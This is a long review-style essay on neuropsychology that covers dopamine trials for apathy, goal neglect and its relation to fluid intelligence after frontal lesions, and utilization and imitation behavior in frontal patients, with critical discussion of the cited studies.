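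The two trials recruited different kinds of patients. Those in the piribedil trial had become apathetic after doctors stopped most of their dopamine drugs, so the treatment replaced some of what they had lost. Hauser and colleagues excluded anyone who had had deep brain stimulation, and 79% of their patients were already taking levodopa. These patients were apathetic despite a regular supply of dopamine, like the medicated patients who turned down small rewards in the apple experiment, so it is less surprising that adding more dopamine did not help them.

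Béreau and colleagues propose a similar division. They think apathy that appears early in Parkinson's disease or after surgery is mainly a loss of motivation and responds to dopamine. They think apathy in advanced disease more often reflects failing executive control, involves several chemical systems and no longer responds to dopamine.

If they are right, untreated patients in the early stages should benefit most. Castrioto, Thobois and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized controlled double-blind study of rotigotine on neuropsychiatric symptoms*, gave 48 such patients rotigotine or a placebo for six months and found no significant benefit from the drug. Apathy scores improved by 8 points on rotigotine and 6.6 points on placebo, on a scale from −36 to 36. The patients had unusually close attention from neurologists and psychologists, which may have helped both groups so much that the drug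 could add little. The dose was also low, so the trial counts against the proposal but doesn't refute it.

The most recent evidence comes from people with mood disorders. In 2026, *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression* reported a trial in 85 people who had lost much of their interest or pleasure in life. Over nine weeks, pramipexole reduced this symptom more than a placebo did, with a moderate effect of 0.62 standard deviations. People taking the drug also did more light physical activity, a result that does not rely on self-report. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that their apathy improved as well. Because these patients were depressed, the results may not apply to people like KD, who had apathy without low mood.

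Totuk and Şahin (2025) note in *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders* that no drug has general approval for treating apathy and that few trials have made it their main target.

### Whether thinking improves along with motivation

In Czernecki and colleagues' study, the patients' apathy fell by half after treatment, but their scores on a dementia scale and several executive tests did not change. If low motivation were only a side effect of poor thinking, a drug that restored motivation should have raised those scores too. With only eight patients, the study could have missed a small improvement, but it is some of the most direct evidence that a drug can change a person's drive without much changing their thinking.

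Other findings suggest a closer connection between apathy and cognition. *Correlation between changes in apathy and cognition in Alzheimer's disease associated apathy* found that, in a six-month trial of methylphenidate in 200 people, those whose apathy worsened also tended to decline on a test of general cognition. The link was weak. Each one-point worsening in apathy went with a loss of about a tenth of a point on the 30-point test, and the spread of the disease could have caused both changes. *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Parkinson's disease* describes a trial in which rivastigmine reduced apathy in Parkinson's patients who had neither dementia nor depression. Rivastigmine is a dementia drug that acts on a different chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Some apathy may therefore depend on systems that also support attention and memory.

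### Survivors of encephalitis lethargica

The most famous recoveries on a dopamine drug came in 1969, when the neurologist Oliver Sacks gave levodopa to survivors of encephalitis lethargica in a New York hospital. This brain inflammation had spread around the world from about 1917 and left many survivors with severe parkinsonism. Some of Sacks's patients had hardly moved or spoken for decades. Many began to walk and talk, some within days. In the same year, according to Thobois and colleagues, several groups treating ordinary Parkinson's disease noticed that levodopa had an "awakening" effect on motivation as well as movement.

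The survivors are poor evidence about motivation because most of them also had great difficulty moving. One of Sacks's patients, Leonard L., could barely move or speak before treatment, yet he spelled out messages on a letter board and wrote book reviews for the hospital magazine. He plainly had both intellect and drive, and levodopa let him move. Within months he became grandiose and sexually driven, and other patients developed tics and became frantically active.

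### Gambling and other compulsions

This kind of excess is now a known side effect of treatment for Parkinson's disease, especially with dopamine agonists. Some patients begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively, or become preoccupied with sex. Others spend hours on pointless repetitive activities such as sorting objects. Neurologists call most of these problems impulse-control disorders.

Thobois and colleagues followed 63 patients before and after surgery. Before the operation, 21 of them had at least one behavioral addiction, and four of those 21 were also taking their dopamine drugs compulsively. A year after the operation, on far less medication, all 21 were free of their addictions. More than half of the 63 patients became apathetic at some point during that year.

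None of the 63 patients had dementia, and their lowest score on the dementia scale before surgery was 128 out of 144. The addictions therefore did not require general intellectual decline, and nothing suggests that the extra drive made anyone more intelligent. But a dementia scale would not reveal trouble learning from losses or resisting temptation, and such trouble could help turn a stronger urge into an addiction.

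Some researchers see apathy and compulsive behavior as two ends of one scale, with too little dopamine activity at one end and too much at the other. The changes after surgery fit this idea well. However, a person can be indifferent to most things and still gamble compulsively, and Béreau and colleagues cite large studies in which apathy and impulsivity occurred in the same people. That overlap would be odd if the two were opposites.

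The risk of compulsions may depend on the type of receptor as well as the amount of dopamine activity. The agonists that doctors most often associate with compulsions act mainly on the D2 and D3 receptors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of tavapadon, which acts on D1 and D5 receptors, in 300 people with early Parkinson's disease. The drug improved their movement, and Medical Dialogues' *Tavapadon Improves Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* reports few impulse-control disorders. But the trial lasted only 27 weeks, and compulsions can take longer to appear.

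Castrioto and colleagues' trial is also hard to reconcile with a single scale. Over six months, a rating of overactive, reward-seeking behavior rose from 0.7 to 2.4 points on rotigotine, but only from 1.0 to 1.3 on placebo. No patient developed a full impulse-control disorder. The drug strengthened some of the patients' urges, yet on the trial's main measure it relieved their apathy no better than a placebo.

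## Knowing a rule but not following it

Some people with frontal damage are willing to do a task and can say exactly what it requires, yet leave out part of it, so low motivation is not the only reason people fail to pursue a goal. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked such patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to raise it. In *The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan and Baddeley recall another patient, who was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet. He started cutting at once. When the examiner pointed out the mistake, he kept cutting and said, "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it."

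John Duncan's group in Cambridge named this failure goal neglect. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) define it as disregarding a task requirement that the person has understood and remembered. They found it extremely common after frontal damage, but also present in some healthy people, particularly those with low fluid intelligence. If the cause is the same in both groups, some patients who seem to have lost only the ability to pursue goals have also lost some of their intelligence.

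### The letter-monitoring task

Examiners had seen such lapses only occasionally, so Duncan's group designed a task that produces them often:

1. The words "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" appear on a screen for one second.
2. Two streams of characters run side by side. A new pair, either two letters or two digits, appears every 0.4 seconds. The person reads aloud the letters on the chosen side and ignores the digits.
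3. After ten pairs, a plus or minus sign flashes in the center for a fifth of a second. A plus means "watch the right side from now on" and a minus means "watch the left". On half the trials, this requires a switch to the other side.
4. Three more pairs follow, and the last two are letters. The ones the person reads out reveal whether they followed the sign.

Before the test begins, the examiner asks what each sign means and repeats the rule until the person answers correctly. Pieces of paper marked PLUS and MINUS stay on the table, on the right and the left, as reminders.

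In Duncan and Baddeley's earlier report on the research, 73 of 90 healthy adults aged 29 to 47 picked up the task fairly quickly. But 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. All 15 stated the rule correctly when the examiner asked again afterward. Five of seven people whose head injuries had mainly damaged the frontal lobes failed the same block of trials.

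The healthy adults, at least, probably had time to switch sides, even though the characters move quickly. In the second block of trials, the examiner first had everyone repeat the rule, and then asked half of them after each trial which sign they had seen and which side they had watched. Seven of the 15 soon began to follow the sign. In a separate group of 41 people in their sixties, the examiner eventually pointed out each mistake, and by the end everyone was using the sign correctly. Once people had followed it in one set of four trials, they rarely failed again. Duncan and Baddeley do not report whether the frontal patients improved similarly.

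### Neglect and fluid intelligence in healthy people

The 90 adults also took Cattell's Culture Fair test, a set of timed puzzles with abstract shapes that measures fluid intelligence. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average showed goal neglect, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above average did. But few people had such extreme scores, and the correlation across the whole group was a modest 0.38.

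Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, declines with age while vocabulary holds up, so the older group allowed a sharper comparison between the two. The group's average IQ was 91 on the Culture Fair test, which measures fluid intelligence, and 107 on a vocabulary test. Neglect correlated at 0.54 with errors on the Culture Fair test but at only 0.05 with vocabulary.

Some people may have done badly on both the letter task and the puzzles because they did not try hard, and vocabulary tests take less effort. Duncan and Baddeley did not measure effort, so they cannot rule this out. Still, the people who ignored the sign followed the other two instructions, which were to read only letters and to start on the correct side.

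Factors other than fluid intelligence also affect whether people neglect goals. One frontal patient with a Culture Fair IQ of 97 failed the task, while two with IQs of 94 and 96 passed. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* (Arabacı, Cakir and Parris, 2024) cites studies, including *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, in which inattentive younger adults neglected goals even after researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

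### High IQ with poor problem-solving

For decades, the normal IQs of many frontal patients seemed to rule out a close connection between the frontal lobes and general intelligence. Duncan's answer depends on how psychologists measure general intelligence. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a common factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them.

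One way to estimate *g* is to average scores on many different tests, each of which may be only weakly related to it. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the IQ test clinicians use most, works like this. The other way is to use a single test strongly related to *g*, usually a test of fluid intelligence such as the Culture Fair test or Raven's matrices. The two methods give similar results in healthy people, but they may not after a brain injury, because many WAIS questions draw on crystallized intelligence.

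In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995) tested this idea on frontal patients with superior WAIS scores, whom others had cited as proof that frontal damage spares intelligence. The patients were impaired by 20 to 60 points on tests of fluid intelligence. Three such patients in Duncan and Baddeley's report, all with large frontal lesions and obvious behavioral problems, had WAIS IQs of 126, 130 and 128 but Culture Fair IQs of 87, 109 and 99.

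Some of this gap is expected, because people chosen for an exceptional score on one test usually score closer to average on another. If the two tests correlate at 0.7 in healthy people, people with a WAIS IQ of 128 would average about 120 on the Culture Fair test (100 + 0.7 × 28). The three patients averaged 98, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) note in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* that the 1995 study found no such gap in five patients with damage outside the frontal lobes.

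The seven patients who did the letter task provide a separate check because they were not selected for a high IQ. Duncan's group compared each one with two or three healthy people of the same sex and similar age, social background and reading ability. The patients' Culture Fair IQs were 11 points lower on average, which is a real loss but much smaller than the gap in the three patients with high WAIS scores. The loss ranged from 22 points in one patient to none in another.

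### Turning instructions into a plan

Duncan proposes that solving abstract puzzles and following the plus sign in the letter task both require a person to build a "task model", a mental program that sets out the parts of a task and when to do each one. The letter task's instructions contain several requirements, which the person has to turn into a working plan. If the model is too weak to hold them all, some never control behavior, even though the person can still recall the words of the instructions.

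A matrix problem requires something similar. The shapes may vary in outline, length and shading, and the missing piece has to be right in all three. The test-taker has to identify these features without being told to look for them, and keep them all in mind while choosing an answer. According to Duncan, people who are good at assembling such programs do better on every kind of task, but their advantage is greatest when a task is new and has many parts.

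If so, neglect should depend on how many rules a person has to set up, not just on how much they have to do at once. Duncan and Baddeley first tested this by adding a second task for 38 adults. Dots appeared above or below the letters, and people had to press a matching key. When the examiner explained the dots first, people missed an average of 3.2 of them in the first block, and misses were almost unrelated to Culture Fair errors (correlation 0.12). When the examiner explained the dots last, after the complicated letter task, people missed an average of 6.6, and the correlation rose to 0.64. However, the order of the instructions made no difference to neglect of the plus and minus signs, and the groups were small.

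Later experiments separated the two kinds of complexity more clearly. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) report that people are more likely to neglect a rule if the instructions included other rules, even when they know they will not need the others for the current trials. The neglect therefore seems to arise when people set up the task, rather than from having too much to do while carrying it out.

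In the 2012 experiment, 88 adults did two new tasks with five rules each. Pictures of animals or colored shapes appeared for two seconds at a time, and the rules determined which key to press. Participants had to describe every rule correctly before starting, yet for 28% of the rules, they got fewer than a quarter of the trials right. They could still state the rule at the end in about two-thirds of these cases, but forgetting may have caused some of the failures in the remaining third.

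Performance on these tasks correlated with Culture Fair IQ at 0.57, and the figure was the same when the researchers left out rules that people had forgotten. Tests of short-term memory had weaker correlations, from 0.35 for remembering words while doing arithmetic to 0.45 for remembering a sequence of positions, though the difference between 0.45 and 0.57 could have been due to chance. The examiner had explained every rule, so the tasks involved no hidden problem to solve. These results are some of the best evidence for Duncan's view that fluid intelligence tests measure the ability to organize new behavior, and not only to discover an answer.

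A brain-imaging study, *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, gave people either two rules or four. Only one rule applied at any moment, so each step was equally complicated. With four rules, people missed more targets, and the frontal and parietal regions that Duncan links to fluid intelligence responded less to the important pictures.

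Other evidence fits the theory less well. Duncan and Baddeley expected that generating random digits would also depend on the brain's general control system, because people have to avoid every familiar sequence. But in their 41 older participants, performance on the task was almost unrelated to Culture Fair scores, so not every task that seems to require careful control depends on fluid intelligence.

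Anderson's rival explanation is that adults differ in intelligence mainly because some process information faster than others. One measure of speed is inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to judge which of two lines is longer. It correlates with IQ at about 0.5, nearly as strongly as the rule tasks do. Speed may well contribute to scores on the matrices, but it does not easily explain goal neglect, because the older people in the letter task eventually followed the sign even though the characters were moving as fast as before.

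### Where damage lowers fluid intelligence

Certain regions of the frontal and parietal lobes become active during almost any demanding task, whether it involves words, pictures or numbers. Duncan calls them the multiple-demand network and thinks they assemble the task model. If he is right, damage to these regions should reduce fluid intelligence more than damage elsewhere does.

Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tested this in 80 people with long-standing brain injuries. A 2010 study of the same patients had found that the amount of damage to the frontal or parietal lobes predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the temporal lobes did not. However, the frontal and parietal lobes also contain language regions, so damage to those regions might have impaired the patients' reasoning.

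Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so the researchers used data from 33 healthy people to predict each patient's original score from age and reading ability, and subtracted this estimate from the actual score. They then laid each lesion over maps made from healthy people's brain scans, which showed how likely each point was to belong to the multiple-demand network or the language network.

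Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.30). Damage to the language network had almost no correlation with the loss (0.04). This supports Duncan's theory, but the first correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reported a stronger correlation of −0.53 between damage to the multiple-demand network and Culture Fair IQ in 32 patients. The correlation weakened to −0.39 without nine people who had taken part in the earlier research.

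The largest lesion study came to a different conclusion. Cipolotti and colleagues gave 12 of Raven's advanced matrices to 227 people with a stroke, tumor or similar lesion on one side of the brain, and to 165 healthy people.

| Group | Average correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people | 8.7 |
| Left frontal damage | 7.7 |
| Right frontal damage | 6.5 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.0 |
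| Right damage outside the frontal lobes | 8.1 |

After adjustment for age and estimated earlier IQ, only the frontal groups scored significantly below healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worst. Patients whose lesions overlapped the multiple-demand network did no worse than the others, and the share of a lesion inside the network did not predict scores.

Lesion mapping is difficult because strokes and tumors tend to damage certain neighboring areas together. If one of those areas matters for reasoning, the others will appear to matter too. To address this, Cipolotti and colleagues divided the brain into small cubes and treated them as points in a network. They gave each link between two cubes two numbers, one for how often lesions damaged both cubes and one for how badly patients with that damage did on the matrices. Using a statistical model that kept these numbers separate,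 they looked for areas associated with poor reasoning and not just with frequent damage. They found a mainly right frontal network, with a weak contribution from the right parietal lobe.

This result seriously challenges the idea that fluid intelligence depends on a network spread across both sides of the brain, but it is weaker evidence against the multiple-demand network than it first appears. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, so the comparison group was small. The study also measured damage as the share of each lesion that fell inside the network. A tiny lesion entirely inside the network counts as 100% involvement, while a huge lesion that destroys far more of the network may count as 30%. Woolgar and colleagues instead measured how much of the network each patient had lost, which is closer to what Duncan's theory is about. When Cipolotti and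 colleagues analyzed parts of the network separately, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores.

Both research groups agree that frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence, but many patients don't show this loss. Cipolotti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which frontal patients did no worse on the WAIS matrix problems than patients with damage elsewhere. In their own study, frontal patients averaged about 1.6 fewer correct answers than healthy people, and many must have scored in the normal range.

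### Which failures fluid intelligence explains

Patients with frontal lobe damage do badly on many tests of executive function. If a loss of fluid intelligence causes these failures, patients should do as well as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, Roca, Parr and colleagues found that they did on the Wisconsin card-sorting test.

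Researchers have made similar comparisons across several tests and illnesses. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) reviews results from patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia, and adds a study of 15 people with schizophrenia. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* (Chan, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 39 people with frontal lesions. The table combines these findings with those of Smith and colleagues.

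| Test | What the person has to do | Deficit after allowing for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin card sorting | Discover a sorting rule that changes without notice | Disappears |
| Trail Making, part B | Join numbers and letters in alternating order | Disappears |
| Verbal fluency | Produce words from a starting letter | Disappears in some studies, remains in others |
| Stroop test | Name the ink color of a conflicting color word | Remains |
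| Delayed switching | Change tasks after a long run of the same task | Remains |
| Multitasking | Divide time between several open-ended jobs | Remains |
| Social cognition | Work out what other people think or feel | Remains |

A deficit that "disappears" may still be there, because a small study can easily miss it. The schizophrenia study had only 29 participants, including the healthy ones. But a multitasking deficit still appeared after the same adjustment, so the tests do seem to differ. There are also individual exceptions, such as the 78-year-old woman with strokes in both thalami, who did well on matrices but failed at card sorting.

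Verbal fluency is the clearest point of disagreement. Chan and colleagues found that frontal patients scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on Raven's matrices but 1.30 below them on fluency, producing an average of 31 words compared with 50. The fluency deficit remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence.

A rough calculation shows why the adjustment made so little difference. Fluency and Culture Fair scores correlated at 0.41 in Woolgar and colleagues' patients. At that strength, a loss of 0.46 standard deviations in fluid intelligence predicts a fall in fluency of only about 0.19 standard deviations (0.46 × 0.41). Even a perfect correlation would predict a fall of only 0.46. A 12-item matrix test is not very precise and may understate the patients' loss of fluid intelligence, but it would have to be extremely unreliable to account for the rest of the fall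 in fluency.

Damage to language regions probably explains some of the remaining deficit. After removing the effect of fluid intelligence, Woolgar and colleagues found lower fluency in patients with more damage to the language network, but not in those with more damage to the multiple-demand network. Chan and colleagues found that patients with left frontal damage produced 27 words, compared with 38 for those with right frontal damage, although the two groups had similar matrix scores. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency cannot be reduced to fluid intelligence. The results may differ partly because Duncan's group often uses the timed Culture Fair test, while Chan and colleagues used untimed matrices. Fluency tests are also timed, so adjusting for a timed intelligence test may remove some of the effect of slowness.

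In Chan and colleagues' study, the Stroop deficit was 0.69 standard deviations and also remained after the adjustment. This finding is less secure because only 23 of the 39 patients took the test. In *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions*, frontal patients' Stroop scores did not differ significantly from those of healthy people.

The test of delayed switching is particularly relevant to goal neglect because, as in the letter task, people had to notice an inconspicuous sign while concentrating on something else. Smith and colleagues had people judge either pictures or words, depending on which corners of a small square were slightly rounded. The square changed after 4, 6 or 12 trials. Healthy people switched as quickly after 12 trials as after 4, but patients took about two-thirds of a second longer after 12. The patients usually switched eventually,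 so this was more slowness than neglect. The extra delay was almost unrelated to fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.10, so low fluid intelligence does not seem to explain every difficulty in switching tasks.

### Stimulating the frontal cortex

Lesion studies show the effects of losing frontal tissue. Arabacı and colleagues instead used magnetic pulses to boost activity in the left lateral prefrontal cortex of 26 healthy adults (average age 26). Each person did the letter-monitoring task once after 20 minutes of real stimulation and once after sham stimulation, in which only the edge of the magnetic coil touched the scalp.

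The researchers concluded that stimulation reduced goal neglect, mainly in people who did well on matrix problems. The average scores hardly support a general benefit. People scored 88% after real stimulation and 87% after sham stimulation on trials that required switching sides, and 76% and 83% on trials that required staying on the same side. The benefit appeared only in a statistical analysis that accounted for age and matrix scores.

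Most of these young adults were already doing well, so they had little room to improve. The sham treatment also felt different from the real one, although nobody reported being suspicious. The experiment is at most weak evidence that the left prefrontal cortex helps people keep to a rule. It also gives little reason to think the treatment would help the people most prone to goal neglect, since those with lower matrix scores did not clearly benefit.

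### How goal neglect differs from inertia

People who neglect a goal still work on the task, reading out letters or pressing keys, but one requirement has no effect on what they do. People with abulia or auto-activation deficit may not start at all, even when they have only one simple thing to do.

Prompts also have only a brief effect in auto-activation deficit, whereas healthy people who began following the plus and minus signs after a reminder usually kept doing so, as if the rule had become part of their plan. A proper comparison would require giving both kinds of patient the letter task and measuring how long a reminder helps.

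Fluid intelligence separates the two conditions most clearly. LD, the heroin overdose patient, had an average score on Raven's matrices while he was still badly inert, so difficulty solving new problems cannot explain his inertia. It can explain some goal neglect, although the correlations in healthy people, from 0.38 to 0.56, leave more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Even with high WAIS scores, frontal patients who can state a rule but do not follow it are therefore poor evidence that intelligence can survive while goal pursuit collapses, unless they also do well on a test of fluid intelligence.

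## Acting on whatever objects are in reach

People with utilization behavior start actions easily, but they pick up and use whatever is within reach, even when nobody has asked them to and the action serves no purpose of their own. The French neurologist François Lhermitte, who named the condition, tested for it by touching a patient's palms and fingers with everyday objects for about half a minute. He gave no instructions and answered no questions, because he assumed a healthy person would ask what to do. *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval* (Chapados Noreau, 2014) gives the example of a patient who, with a carafe of water and a glass within reach, fills the glass and drinks.

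These actions can be quite skilled. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) notes that a patient can hang a picture on a wall, measuring and hammering in the right order. People with utilization behavior also accept the actions as their own and say they wanted to do them, unlike people with alien limb syndrome, who may complain that an arm is moving by itself.

*Loss of autonomy in humans* (Cambier, 1999) reports that Lhermitte's early experience came from 40 patients with damage to both frontal lobes and 5 with damage to one. He never saw the behavior in healthy people or in patients whose lesions spared the frontal lobes. However, his 1983 paper gave anatomical details for only five patients with the behavior, and Chapados Noreau points out that all five had massive damage extending well beyond the frontal cortex.

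### Imitation and the environmental dependency syndrome

Many of Lhermitte's patients also copied the examiner's gestures, such as clapping or a military salute, without being told to. He called this imitation behavior. By Cambier's count, Lhermitte's group had studied 125 patients by 1986, of whom 40 imitated but did not use objects and 35 did both. In a paper on these 75 patients that year, Lhermitte and two colleagues treated utilization as a further stage of the decline that begins with imitation.

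In a second paper, *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II* (1986), Lhermitte described two patients with damage to one frontal lobe. He observed them in a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, an apartment and a gift shop. They behaved "as though implicit in the environment was an order" to respond to each place. Iaccarino and colleagues report that when Lhermitte described his home as a museum, the patients stared at the furniture and commented on each picture. Lhermitte named this condition environmental dependency syndrome and considered it a loss of personal autonomy.

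The patients' personalities also affected how they responded. A person's past can matter too. In a later case, doctors took a former teacher with damage to both frontal lobes into a lecture room with a board and pens, and he soon began treating the doctors as his pupils.

The museum visit is weaker evidence than the teacher's lesson, which is harder to explain as politeness. Guests who are told that a home is a museum know how they are expected to behave, and a healthy guest might also have commented on the pictures to be polite.

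### How an object could trigger an action

Lhermitte thought that the parietal lobes, toward the back of the brain, draw people to explore and handle what they see and touch, and that the frontal lobes restrain this tendency. Frontal damage would then release it.

In *Attention to Action* (1980), the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice had already published a more detailed model of how people control actions. They wanted to explain why people can carry out familiar routines with little thought but need to concentrate on new or dangerous actions. The first four steps below describe the model's automatic level, which they called contention scheduling, and the fifth describes its second level, supervisory control.

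1. The brain stores each well-learned routine as a schema, a kind of program for an action. A large schema, such as driving, activates smaller ones, such as steering and braking.
2. Each schema has trigger conditions. The better the current situation matches them, the more active the schema becomes.
3. Active schemas compete. Those that need the same hand, or the same mental process, inhibit one another.
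4. A schema takes control of behavior when its activation passes a threshold. It then runs until it reaches its goal, something switches it off, or it lacks something it needs.
5. A supervisory system can raise or lower the activation of any schema. It is needed when a task is new, dangerous or badly learned, when it requires planning, or when a person has to resist a habit. It never selects an action directly.

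On this account, the sight of a carafe and a glass activates everyone's routine for pouring a drink. A healthy person waiting for a doctor's next question suppresses the routine. If damage has weakened the supervisory system, the routine passes its threshold and the patient pours a drink.

In the model, motivation is separate from supervision. It acts more slowly and favors routines that serve a person's long-term goals. In principle, a person could therefore lose either one and keep the other.

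### Whether the examiner seems to be asking

Shallice and his colleagues objected to Lhermitte's method in *The origins of utilization behaviour* (1989) because an examiner who puts a glass in someone's hand and waits in silence appears to want something. They called utilization "induced" if it appears only when an examiner presents the objects in Lhermitte's way, and "incidental" if it occurs while the patient is supposed to be doing something else and nobody has drawn attention to the objects.

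Their own patient, who had damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes, showed the incidental form. He picked up and used irrelevant objects during other tests, most often in the short breaks between tasks. He also did this more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during those that involved looking and using his hands.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model could explain this pattern. Suppose that pouring a drink requires an activation of 10, and that a carafe within reach supplies 12. A healthy supervisory system subtracts 4, leaving 8, so the person does not pour. Without supervision, the activation stays at 12 and the patient pours. If the patient is busy drawing, competition for the hands might subtract 3, leaving 9, so he does not pour. Listening to a question might subtract only 1, leaving 11, so he pours while he listens.

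This patient's behavior is hard to explain as a response to an implied request, but the incidental form may be unusual. Besnard, Allain and colleagues compared the two methods in *Utilization behavior* (2010). According to Chapados Noreau, each method revealed utilization in three frontal patients. When the same researchers tested 30 frontal patients a year later, 3 used objects under Lhermitte's method and none did under Shallice's.

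The group also devised a third method, in which the examiner suddenly uncovers objects in front of patients while they describe how they would do an everyday activity. Twelve of the 30 frontal patients showed utilization. Describing an action and seeing a suitable object may both activate the same routine. But people explaining how to do something may also pick up an object just to demonstrate.

### Poor control or a misunderstanding

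If utilization results from weak supervisory control, people who show it should do badly on tests of executive function. *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena* (Besnard, Allain and colleagues, 2011) tested this in 60 patients: 30 with frontal damage, 20 with damage to deeper structures and 10 with damage toward the back of the brain. Utilization and imitation were specific to the frontal group. But frontal patients who showed these behaviors did no worse on executive tests than those who did not, except for a difference in Stroop completion time.

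The researchers instead proposed a "social hypothesis", in which a patient sees the examiner produce an object or make a gesture, wrongly concludes that the examiner wants a response, and gives one. Shallice had suggested that Lhermitte's procedure was ambiguous for anyone. Under the social hypothesis, frontal patients are especially likely to misunderstand it because they have trouble working out what other people intend. The hypothesis also explains imitation better than the idea of overlearned routines does, since a patient may copy a gesture that is not a habit.

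In two later studies, Besnard's group did not find the expected link between utilization or imitation behavior and difficulty understanding other people's mental states. In one, only four patients showed either behavior, and only one of them had this difficulty. In the other, few frontal patients had it. The studies were too limited to rule out the hypothesis.

Degenerative diseases provide more cases. *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* (2013) reports on 21 people with progressive supranuclear palsy, which impairs movement and disrupts circuits between the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia, and 18 with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia, which first changes behavior and motivation. Of the 39 patients, 34 grasped at things or imitated the examiner, but only 2 showed utilization behavior. Grasping was related to scores on every executive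 test except the Stroop, while imitation was not related to executive scores. The two behaviors were also associated with tissue loss in different parts of the brain, so they may have different causes.

In *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues compared the two explanations in 32 people with bvFTD. The patients read short stories in which someone commits a faux pas, then said whether it was intentional and how the victim would feel. They also took several executive tests. Thirteen patients imitated the examiner and five used objects. Two of those five did not imitate, which is hard to reconcile with Lhermitte's view that imitation comes first.

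Both kinds of test helped to predict imitation. The predictive scores were those for understanding the characters' minds, for two aspects of card sorting, and for repeating a sequence of hand movements. None of the scores predicted utilization, but five cases are too few to show much.

Even the result for imitation needs confirmation. The researchers let a computer choose the best combination from a dozen test scores, which can easily produce a good fit by chance in a sample of 32. The resulting formula is also odd, because success at finding rules in the card-sorting test and failure to stop repeating old mistakes both push the predicted imitation score in the same direction.

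Other evidence supports the executive explanation. *Relationships between Environmental Dependency and Closing-in in Patients with Fronto-temporal Dementia* (2014) found environmental dependency in more than half of 31 people with bvFTD, and the patients who showed it scored lower on frontal tests.

The social hypothesis also does not easily explain behavior outside the clinic. Flanagan and colleagues note that caregivers report utilization more often than doctors observe it. A patient at home cannot be misreading an examiner, though he might be misreading his family. Caregivers may also count some ordinary fidgeting as a symptom. Misunderstanding may well contribute to imitation, but it explains incidental utilization less convincingly.

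### How common utilization behavior is

Estimates of how often utilization behavior occurs vary widely. In *Imitation and Utilization Behavior* (1996), De Renzi, Cavalleri and Facchini tested Lhermitte's claim that imitation and utilization are a frequent and reliable sign of frontal disease. Only 2 of their 52 frontal patients showed utilization behavior. Iaccarino and colleagues cite a study that found it in 78% of people with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia and in nobody with Alzheimer's disease. That study drew on patients' histories as well as direct tests.

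| Patients | Used objects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 125 patients studied by Lhermitte's group | 28% | Cambier |
| 52 with frontal damage | 4% | De Renzi and colleagues |
| 30 with frontal damage, Lhermitte's method | 10% | Besnard and colleagues |
| The same 30, describing activities | 40% | Besnard and colleagues |
| 20 with damage limited to the frontal cortex | 5% | Chapados Noreau |
| 39 with progressive supranuclear palsy or bvFTD | 5% | *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* |
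| 32 with mild bvFTD | 16% | Flanagan and colleagues |
| People with bvFTD, including histories | 78% | Iaccarino and colleagues |

Differences in method and disease severity account for some of this variation. Flanagan and colleagues' patients were at an early stage, while the studies with the highest rates included people with more advanced dementia.

The extent of the damage probably also matters. Chapados Noreau and Michael Petrides studied 20 people whose lesions went no deeper than the frontal cortex and the white matter just beneath it, along with 16 people with temporal lobe damage and 20 healthy people. During a longer testing session, the examiner put six sets of objects on the desk, one set at a time, and watched silently for 30 seconds.

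One person in each group showed utilization behavior. A frontal patient poured water and drank it, and a temporal patient scribbled on a sheet of paper. A healthy woman with an IQ above 120 took a tissue from a desk and wiped the examiner's laptop screen, though she may just have thought it was dirty. Many more people briefly handled an object without using it (65% of the frontal patients, 50% of the temporal patients and 40% of the healthy people), but the differences between groups could easily have arisen by chance.

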